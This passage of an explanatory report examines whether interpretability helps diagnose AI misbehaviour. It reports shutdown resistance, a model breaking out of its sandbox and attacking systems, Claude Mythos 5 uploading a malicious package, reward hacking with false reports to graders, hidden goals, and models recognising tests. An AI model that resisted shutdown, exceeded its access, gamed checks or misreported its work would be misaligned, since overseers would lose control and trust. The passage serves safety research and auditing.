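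OpenAI solved a comparable puzzle without looking inside its models. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff later noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but two-thirds of the mentions of goblins. They compared training answers with and without such words and found that the reward meant to encourage the personality usually scored the answers with them higher. The habit had then spread to answers outside that personality. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered mentions of such creatures out of its training data.

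Mentions of goblins are easy to count, but data searches work less well when nobody knows where to look. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate why a deliberately flawed model misbehaved. The cause lay in documents from the first stage of its training. Agents that could search only that stage found the documents almost immediately, and descriptions of the model's activations didn't help them further. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they assumed the fault came from a later stage and mostly searched there. The descriptions raised the success rate of these agents.

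The Russian case probably falls between these two. Nobody has compared a team that had the activations with one that had only the replies and the training data, so we don't know how much time the activations saved. The evidence suggests that the activations gave the developers a good reason to check the right data sooner, but not that the developers would have missed the fault without them.

An earlier diagnosis can still help. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the source of the goblins, so it had the same habit, and OpenAI had to suppress it with an added instruction. The same delay would have done more damage if the habit had been more harmful. But reading activations takes substantial computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the main stage of training a tool to describe activations took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and the tool writes about 500 tokens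 (words or pieces of words) for each activation. That is reasonable for a puzzle that couldn't be solved with less computation, but not for checking everything a model does.

Interpretability can help catch misuse even if alignment is easy. People can still ask a well-aligned model for help with something dangerous, and probes can detect such requests with very little extra compute. A separate AI model that reads the conversation could do the same job, so the main advantage of a probe here is that it uses less compute.

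## What has interpretability explained about models that went wrong?

Answering in Russian and mentioning goblins are fairly harmless habits, but in 2025 researchers found that a small amount of flawed training data could make a model malicious, even on subjects the data didn't cover. When this happens, developers want to know what the training changed, and whether the model has acquired bad aims or has only misunderstood something. Interpretability researchers have since studied this fault closely, so it is a good test of whether understanding what went wrong inside a model leads to a better fix.

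### Insecure code and broad malice

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. According to a press summary by Nature Asia (2026), the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. When the researchers asked for its philosophical thoughts, for example, it sometimes replied that AI should enslave humanity. They named the effect emergent misalignment.

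Their control experiments already gave a clue to the cause. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code presented as educational. Flawed code therefore had the effect only when the examples showed an assistant secretly adding flaws for someone who had not asked for them. The model may have learned to act like the sort of assistant that would do that.

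### The toxic persona

OpenAI researchers looked for this assistant inside the model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) began by showing that the effect did not depend on code. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and each time it became broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

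To find out what the training had changed, they ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning and passed its activations through an SAE with 2.1 million features. For each feature *i* they computed

*Δᵢ = average fᵢ after fine-tuning − average fᵢ before*

and kept the 1,000 features that had risen most. They then used steering to test which of these caused the misbehaviour. Ten features made the original model misbehave when turned up and improved the misaligned models when turned down.

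The strongest of these features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Most of the others responded to sarcasm, satire or fiction. The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, some of them nasty, from its original training text. When developers then fine-tune it on bad advice, strengthening its imitation of a character who would give such advice is an easy way to make the training answers more likely. The model then also shows that character's other habits, whatever the subject.

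In these experiments, the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones. Other features matched finer differences. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had a more active "sarcasm in fiction" feature and gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice.

The researchers could also have guessed much of this without an SAE, by reading a model's reasoning. They trained o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model became misaligned too, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". Reading the reasoning alone would not have tested whether the persona caused the behaviour.

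The SAE was more useful as an early warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, misaligned answers appeared only once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active at 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. However, the researchers knew which feature to watch because they had already seen the misalignment. They also ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data, as if nobody had yet noticed a problem. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were in the top 100, so an auditor might have found them by reading a hundred labels, but would not have known which ones affected behaviour.

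The misaligned model was easy to repair, and doing so required no information about its internals. Fine-tuning it on 120 examples of secure code cut its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Using a similar number of correct answers about health instead cut the rate to 0.5%, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features whose activity fell during the bad training. The one that fell most is normally active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and on text with the tone of clear, practical instructions. Turning it back up reduced misaligned answers to below 1% in all the misaligned models, without making them incoherent. Turning such features down in the original model often did little harm. Training on bad advice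 therefore seems both to strengthen a malicious character and to weaken the helpful one that would otherwise suppress it.

### One direction shared by many models

Soligo and colleagues reached a similar explanation without an SAE. According to Wang and colleagues' description of the method, they took a small misaligned model and made a steering vector, *v*, by subtracting its average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding *v* to an aligned model made it misaligned. Removing the part of each activation that lay along *v* made many misaligned models behave better, not only the one *v* came from. Soligo and colleagues call the representations "convergent" because different bad datasets seem to push models in the same direction. They also found separate directions for particular kinds of misbehaviour, so the common direction is only part of the explanation.

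Persona vectors, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, use the same subtraction but start from a named trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that an automated process can compute such a vector from just a written description of the trait. Developers can then monitor how strongly a model's activations point along the vector, and subtract the vector if training has shifted the model's character. VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic let you decode and direct an LLM's personality* describes such shifts as a possible unintended result of training. Researchers have also tried to prevent these shifts by steering the model during training.

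A persona vector can only reveal a trait that somebody thought to name. It may also become less accurate once the model stops acting like a normal assistant, which is when accuracy matters most. Researchers usually compute these vectors while the model is acting as an assistant, but *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that models encode the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently depending on the character they are playing.

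### How well has the explanation held up?

Several 2026 studies suggest that both the effect and its explanation are more complicated than they seemed. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. The model recovered within 40 good examples and then resisted the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. This casts some doubt on how general OpenAI's quick repair is, though OpenAI used a different model and different data.

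Rao and colleagues also tested an internal sign of misalignment. Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden change in the direction of the weights that fine-tuning adds. They saw such a change around step 200 of the first round but not in later rounds, and across training it did not consistently accompany bad behaviour. They did not test OpenAI's persona features, which could still be reliable. But their result shows why researchers should test an internal sign on new training runs before relying on it to detect misalignment.

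*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* questions the persona story more directly. If a misaligned model has only taken on a toxic character, it should resemble an ordinary model playing one. The researchers found marked differences. Models trained on insecure code gave answers bunched near the top of the scale, while role-playing models gave more structured answers. The researchers interpret this as a breakdown in how the model handles characters. Steering experiments can't easily rule this out, because a feature might control much of the bad behaviour without accurately describing it.

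Researchers also disagree about how to measure the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that scores change substantially when a different judge grades the same answers, and that why narrow training has such broad effects remains contested. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on test prompts before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to those prompts would be afterwards. If this works on realistic training runs, developers could use it to choose which questions to test most carefully.

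### Misalignment from reward hacking

Few developers would deliberately train a model on insecure code. Reward hacking is more likely to have the same effect, because training then rewards the model for cheating on its tasks, which the model may represent as wrong.

Anthropic tested this in November 2025, in a study led by Monte MacDiarmid. The researchers taught a model about possible hacks, either in its prompt or by training it on documents that described them, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training environments. One hack ended the program before the tests could fail, and another altered the test report to show a pass. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises the result as strong and consistent misalignment, including sabotage, cooperation with malicious people and pretending to be aligned.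 It lists three remedies that worked: preventing the hacking, giving the model more varied safety training, and "inoculation prompting", which tells the model during training that the hack is acceptable.

Inoculation prompting follows the same logic as the educational framing in Betley's experiment. The model still learns the hack, but it doesn't learn that it is the kind of model that cheats. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the approach is sound but presumably won't work fully on sufficiently advanced AI.

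The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the study with four open models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) found that reward hacking was easy to produce but misalignment was inconsistent. The table shows two of its most misaligned runs from the setting where models learned about the hacks from documents.

| Test | Olmo, 7 billion parameters | Olmo, 32 billion parameters |
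|---|---|---|
| Framing a colleague | 65.0% | 25.0% |
| Disrupting a monitor | 4.0% | 9.0% |
| Questions about alignment | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| Betley's questions | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| Overall score | 12.8% | 6.3% |

The smaller model's increase may not be entirely due to hacking, since a control model that could not hack also became more misaligned. Inoculation prompts didn't clearly help, and the highest rates on the colleague and monitor tests came from models that had received them. The researchers suspect that their open models are less likely than Claude to conclude from a hack that they are bad, because they have a weaker sense of themselves or don't see hacking as wrong.

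All of these findings come from behavioural tests, and the remedies change a model's prompts or training. The best evidence from a model's internals is in an appendix to OpenAI's persona paper. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 hacked coding solutions, and it scored 0% on their main misalignment test. Yet its toxic persona feature was more active than in a comparison model that did not hack, although less active than in models trained on bad advice. Other behavioural tests revealed misbehaviour that the main test had missed. The hacking model more often pretended to have used tools it lacked, and more often removed safety checks to improve a result. By comparing its features with the original model's, the researchers also found a "deception" feature that increased pretended tool use when they turned it up.

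The persona feature responded to a fault other than the one the researchers had used to find it, which counts in its favour. But a developer could have found out what the model was doing wrong from tests for deception, not from the feature.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated tests, the trained model, "Hacker-Opus", broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It also gave advice on building bioweapons when this would satisfy a grader. The model never made unauthorised attacks before this training, so the researchers could identify reward hacking as a plausible cause just by comparing its behaviour before and after. But when there was no clear grader and no rewarding way to misbehave, Hacker-Opus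 appeared aligned. One of the researchers wrote that ordinary alignment tests would hardly have caught it, and that auditors will need new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability.

### Scheming or confused?

The right way to repair a model often depends on why it misbehaved. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that several models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script while solving maths problems, which could be a sign of self-preservation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used this case to test whether it could work out why models misbehave.

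Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a version in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to run a command to get each problem and submit all its answers at the end. When it requested the third problem, it was told that running the command again would shut the machine down, so it could obey only by giving up on the task. The researchers counted anything except running the command immediately as resistance, even an attempt to save its work. They then changed the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times.

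| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told beforehand to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing a shutdown overrides all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The researchers got the idea for the clearer instructions from Gemini's written reasoning. Whenever Gemini resisted after the advance warning, it had written that it needed to finish the task or save its progress. The clearer instructions also produced full compliance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, the researchers concluded that Gemini was "simply confused". They never needed white-box methods, which would have taken a lot of resources to use on such a large model.

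A reader objected that clear instructions might only outweigh a dangerous line of reasoning. The model could still infer that a shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal, and a model with longer-term goals could apply the same reasoning to human control in general. A member of the team replied that wanting to finish a task is different from a general drive to survive. The results fit the first explanation and do not rule out a survival drive, but he no longer counted them as evidence for one. This reply leaves much of the reader's concern unanswered, because the concern does not depend on a separate survival drive.

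Later tests showed that the clearer instructions do not work on every model. Palisade's *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, several of which resisted shutdown to complete a simple task. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, stricter instructions mostly reduced resistance, but Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97%. Confusion about priorities does not explain this increase well. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) also reports conflicting findings. A Google DeepMind team found that scheming nearly vanished from its tests once the prompts stopped stressing the model's goal, but university researchers saw Gemini 3 Flash disable another model's shutdown mechanism without any such prompting.

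### When the model's explanation is wrong

Google DeepMind could rely on Gemini's written reasoning because changing the prompt confirmed it. Anthropic had a worse experience in 2026, when it investigated Claude models that had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

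Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic accepted that it believed this. Anthropic retracted that claim in a later assessment. The researchers had gone back to points in the transcript, edited the evidence and let the model continue. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but attacked anyway, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. They also showed its tool results one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, which is neither scheming nor simple confusion.

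The researchers also examined activations, but these gave only weak signs that Claude's statements were sometimes inconsistent with, or more confident than, its internal state. The edited transcripts were therefore the main evidence. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed this incident, because Claude's argument that it was in a simulation also persuaded the monitor. Reasoning can also be misleading about what a model will do. When the UK team penalised a model for drifting too far from its starting point, it more often wrote about solving a problem honestly and then submitted a hack.

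Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the biased reasoning, though it never found a single root cause. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for why two of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring.

### Did looking inside change the repair?

Fixing these models mostly did not require interpretability. Developers can repair emergent misalignment with better data, and they can reduce reward hacking by closing loopholes in their training tasks. Google DeepMind needed only one clearer instruction for the models it tested. The clearest exception is OpenAI's assistant feature, which researchers had to find before they could turn it back up. But ordinary retraining had already reduced misaligned answers to between 0.1% and 0.5%, which left very little for the feature to improve. For faults like these, as with the Russian replies, an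 internal diagnosis can save time and check a guess, but developers could manage without it if alignment is easy.

Interpretability could make more difference when a model's behaviour gives developers no reason to attempt a repair. The model trained on 5% bad data had a perfect score, Hacker-Opus looked aligned when given the wrong tests, and Mythos 5 wrote a convincing excuse. Faults like these belong to worlds where alignment is moderately hard, which is where this use of interpretability has the most to offer. So far, its results there are limited to one feature that rose early in deliberately corrupted models and some weak evidence from Mythos 5.

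The difference would matter most for models that seek reward. OpenAI defines a reward-seeker as a model that adjusts its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards, and points out that the model may seek approval for its own sake or to protect another aim. Both kinds could behave identically during training. Better grading might be enough to correct a model that seeks approval for its own sake, but it could teach the other kind what to hide.

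## Can interpretability find a goal that a model hides?

An auditor has to find the aim behind the behaviour to tell the two kinds of reward-seeker apart. This is the main use people propose for interpretability in worlds where alignment is moderately hard. But nobody can check whether an audit of a real model is right, because nobody knows the model's true aim. Researchers therefore test their tools on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately trained to have a known flaw, using auditors who don't know what the flaw is.

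### The auditing game

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to have dozens of odd habits that all came from one hidden goal. The goal was to get high scores from reward models, the AI graders used during training, by exploiting their mistakes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited the same model, describe how Marks's team made it. The team first trained the model on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These included harmless biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, and harmful ones, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

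An auditor could easily notice chocolate in an odd recipe, but to win the game the auditor had to explain why it was there. Three of the four teams succeeded. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. The winners' tools included both SAEs and searches of the training data, so the game doesn't show that the teams could have won from the model's internals alone.

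Later work gives a reason to doubt it. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), AI agents acted as the auditors and also uncovered hidden goals. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents could win Marks's game with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but not with an SAE whose training text left out the fake Oxford documents. An SAE learns features only for things that come up often enough in its own training text. The successful SAE may therefore have been a complicated way to search the training data for incriminating documents. Such a search would be little help in finding a goal that came from a handful of examples, or from no particular examples.

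### Turning activations into text

The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, is an attempt to read such a goal directly. It produced the descriptions of the activations behind Claude's Russian replies. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study.

The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation. If it comes close, the description must contain much of the information that was in the activation. Training lowers the average reconstruction error,

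*L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²*

where *h* is the original activation, *z* is the verbalizer's description of it and *R(z)* is the reconstructor's attempt to recover it.

The reconstructor learns to predict activations from their descriptions through ordinary supervised training. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones from which the reconstructor recovered the activation most accurately. Plain copies of the model produced nonsense at first, so the researchers first trained both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point, which helped keep its descriptions readable.

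To measure success, they calculated how much of the variation between activations the reconstructor recovers:

*variance explained = 1 − L ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²*

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The summaries alone gave 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised the score to 0.6–0.8. So the descriptions still miss 20 to 40% of the variation, and a hidden goal could be in the part they miss.

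The loss doesn't measure whether a description is true. The two copies could even develop a code in which harmless-looking words carry information that people can't see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

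False details are a bigger problem. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Such errors were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. However, the researchers could check only claims about the text the model was reading. An auditor mostly needs claims about what the model intends, which can't be checked against that text.

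Researchers can test a description without such an original by changing it and seeing what the model does. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet about a hungry animal, and the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the outputs as a steering vector. The model changed its rhyme to match in roughly half the attempts. So the description had captured, though imperfectly, a plan that the model was using.

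NLAs have also produced evidence about a model that nobody had deliberately corrupted. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had used none. The NLA descriptions referred to a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it, though the model wrote nothing about a grader or an intent to mislead. The descriptions fit the behaviour well, but anyone who read the script closely could also have suspected that the line was meant to mislead.

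### Winning the game without the training data

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a stricter test, which repeated Marks's game with an NLA trained only on general text. An AI auditor that had this NLA but not the model's training data found the hidden motive in 12 to 15% of attempts. Without the NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful attempt, the auditor asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and read descriptions of the activations that identified this as a known bias of reward models. Some descriptions named the Oxford study.

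A success rate of 12 to 15% is more useful because a company can repeat an audit. If each attempt had a 13% chance and the attempts were independent, ten of them would find the motive at least once about 75% of the time. But most of the ten reports would be wrong, and the company would need another way to recognise the right one. The NLA also helped much more with the motive than with the habits, since auditors who had it did not find significantly more habits.

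The auditors had help that they might not get in practice. The researchers applied the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they tried a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models. They also changed the scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the old rules undervalued it.

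A harder problem is that the verbalizer started as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already contained the fake study even though its later training text did not. This doesn't make the test unfair, because a company auditing its own model would also start from a copy. But if the model were really deceptive, the company would be relying on a copy of it to describe the original's thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the verbalizer may report honestly anyway, because it is rewarded for capturing everything in the activation. The game can't show whether this is true, because Marks's model learned to conceal its motive in conversation, not to mislead a tool that reads activations.

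### AuditBench

Marks's game has only one target model, while *AuditBench*, from February 2026, has 56. Each of the 56 has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations. An AI investigator questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, then submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. With conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

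The best tools were black-box. In text completion, the investigator gives the model raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. In prefilling, the investigator writes the opening words of the model's answer. None of these helped by itself, partly because the investigator used them badly. For example, it never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. But when a second AI model generated many varied prompts for the tool and ran them all, the success rate rose to 58.0% with text completion, 53.2% with user sampling and 51.6% with prefilling.

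White-box tools helped only on some models. The researchers had planted each behaviour with either documents that described it or conversations that showed it. They had then taught the models not to confess, either with examples of evasive answers or with a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | How they discouraged confessions | Average effect of white-box tools on success |
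|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Examples | Roughly flat, at about 34% |
| Documents | Examples and penalties | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Examples and penalties | Down 3.8 points |

One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this in one of 16 runs by conversation alone and in eight with an SAE, whose features pointed to AI governance. With each of two black-box tools, the investigator found it in 15 runs. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the investigator find this bias. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then found the bias in almost every run.

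Sometimes the investigator missed evidence that the tools had found. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. An SAE showed features for competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The investigator in *AuditBench* was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might have made the connection. *AuditBench* also predates NLAs, so it doesn't show that white-box tools will always do worse than black-box ones. It does show that useful information from inside a model helps an auditor little if the auditor can't use it to choose the right questions.

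In another 2025 game, run by Taylor and colleagues, auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

### Are model organisms a fair test?

Text completion worked best on models trained with documents, where it found up to 86.6% of the hidden behaviours, probably because such models tend to recite what they have read. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) examined smaller versions of the *AuditBench* models, whose training documents described a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. About 15% of their completions mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. In a sample of those completions, 41% had nothing to do with the prompt, and about half of that 41% also revealed the hidden behaviour. For example, when asked what had inspired a book's author, the model trained to flatter people cited PRISM-4's habit of offering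 personalised praise.

A member of the *AuditBench* team replied that its main results came from larger models than the ones with these leak rates. Another reader thought the evidence of general damage was weak but agreed that the planted behaviours were too conspicuous for testing audits. Another group said its tool had exploited the leaks. The tool picks out text to which the flawed model assigns a much higher probability than an ordinary model does, and an auditor using it found 73% of the *AuditBench* behaviours. A model that had developed a goal of its own would have no such documents to recite, so black-box tools might do much worse on it.

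White-box tools may have a similar unfair advantage. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small models, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each produced a given quirk about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirks with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

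The oracle was right 41.1% of the time on models that had learned a quirk directly, but only 16.3% of the time on models that had picked it up by imitating another model's answers. Accuracy was 10.8% when the researchers worked the quirk into part of a model's original training, which is closer to how a real flaw would arise than adding the quirk afterwards. The best results usually came from comparing a model with a version that lacked the quirk, and developers may have no such version when a flaw emerges during ordinary training.

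Artificial flaws can make the tools look too bad as well as too good. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that planting a behaviour often damages a model's general abilities, which affects what auditors can find. They reexamined 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues with the logit lens, which shows the words that a model's activations point towards partway through its computation. The models that had kept more general knowledge showed their quirks more clearly, with a correlation of 0.76.

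Their own medical models gave mixed results. Among models with a planted racial bias, those with better medical accuracy revealed more about the bias, but among models with a planted gender bias, those that had remained better at conversation revealed less. So researchers can't correct a benchmark score simply by lowering it to account for the benchmark being unrealistic. But the studies all show that a tool tested on models made in one way may fail on models made in another.

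Karvonen and colleagues found that activation-reading tools didn't help predict natural behaviours, and they suggest another reason why planted ones are easier. A planted quirk often shows up in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as reward models in a conversation about omelettes, so an auditor can look for concepts that the prompt doesn't contain. But in the natural cases they studied, the cause was usually part of the prompt, like the misleading parameter names that confused Gemma, so nothing in the activations stood out.

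A real hidden goal could resemble either kind. Planner, the imaginary factory scheduler with a hidden goal of gaining computing power, is closer to the planted kind in one respect, because thoughts about seizing computers would look out of place while it was scheduling deliveries. But the auditor could see those thoughts only if Planner had them at the time.

### A goal the model isn't thinking about

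Hubinger raised this problem in a footnote to *Monitoring for deceptive alignment* (2022). The post describes two ways to get evidence that a model is only pretending to be aligned. Auditors can find a situation where the model behaves differently because it thinks nobody is checking, or they can find the deception inside the model before it acts.

The first method works at least on models that don't try to hide what they are doing. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the audit that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an AI auditor identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag either of two harmless ones. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their sabotage. To catch a capable model that does conceal it, auditors have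 to deceive the model by staging a situation that only appears to be unsupervised.

Hubinger thought the second method would be ideal but warned that it could fail even with good tools, because a deceptive model doesn't have to be thinking about its deception. Just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, and may still do it when the chance comes. Until then, it could behave well because it has concluded that pleasing an overseer is generally a good way to gain influence. Segerie quoted this passage in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* as part of his case that auditing for deception was out of reach.

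A reader of Hubinger's post described a model with even less for interpretability to find. It might have learned to do its task when an overseer is present, because training rewarded that, and to pursue something else when alone, much as people act differently around their boss without meaning to deceive anyone. Hubinger replied that such a model would still be quite dangerous, and harder to detect than a deliberately deceptive one.

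This limits his 2025 argument that a model which gets better at acting aligned does not clearly get better at not thinking about the act. Until an opportunity arises, the model may have nothing to avoid thinking about. The goal, or the disposition to form it, would still be in the weights, but SAEs, NLAs and activation oracles all read activations, which depend on what the model is processing at the time. In Marks's game, a request for a recipe was enough to bring out the hidden motive, but to bring out a motive like Planner's, auditors might first have to convince the model that it could get away with acting on that motive.

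## Can interpretability help people test and oversee models?

A staged opportunity to misbehave reveals a hidden motive only if the model believes the opportunity is real. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can invalidate a behavioural test without any sign of this in the results.

Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *s* of trials. It misbehaves at a rate *m* in those trials and at a rate *r* in the ones it takes for real. If the trials are otherwise alike, the test measures

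*measured rate = s · m + (1 − s) · r*

Developers mostly want to know *r*, the rate at which the model misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test. If the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 80% of tests, a measured misbehavior rate of 1% means *r* is 5%. If it always suspects a test, the measured rate is zero whatever *r* is.

If alignment is easy, this hardly matters, because a model with good aims acts the same way whether or not it suspects a test. *m* and *r* are then equal, and the result is right. *m* and *r* differ most in a model that behaves well in order to pass the test. More capable models also tend to recognise tests more easily, so a clean result is least reliable when alignment is very hard.

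Developers can discard the trials in which a model mentions a test, but this works only if the model mentions every suspicion. Anthropic doubted that Claude Haiku 4.5 did. The company withheld the full results of three scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, according to a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes. The model had often mentioned that it recognised these scenarios as tests, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised them when it didn't mention it.

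By October 2026 the problem had led to a dispute between Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had given Claude Mythos 5 hacking exercises with a live internet connection. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that the two organisations disagree about whether better training or awareness of the evaluation explains the improvement. Better training would mean that *r* has fallen, while more awareness would mean only that *s* has risen.

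### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

Anthropic had faced the same question a year earlier. Older Claude models had sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged research in Anthropic's simulated scenarios. When Anthropic ran about 52,000 such prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model acted deceptively twice. It was also far more likely than its predecessors to raise the possibility that it was being tested. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes the investigation that followed, which Anthropic believed was the first white-box audit of a leading model before release.

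The researchers first compared SAE features early and late in the last stage of training. Several of the features that rose most on the misalignment tests related to fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety. On one set of tests, they measured the features on the prompts before the model had written anything, so the model's own remarks about tests could not have caused the rise there.

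They also exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and the older Sonnet 4. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and they computed

*amplified score = new score + α · (new score − old score)*

With *α* at 1, the amplified model said more often that a scenario was a test, sometimes in scenarios where Sonnet 4.5 itself had not said so. This suggested that Sonnet 4.5 had some awareness that it was being tested which it did not express.

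To test whether the awareness affected behaviour, the researchers steered against it with 14 vectors. Ten were SAE features. The other four came from pairs of short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers took the difference between the activations at the ends of the two sentences and steered towards "real" at every token, which should make a scene more convincing to the model.

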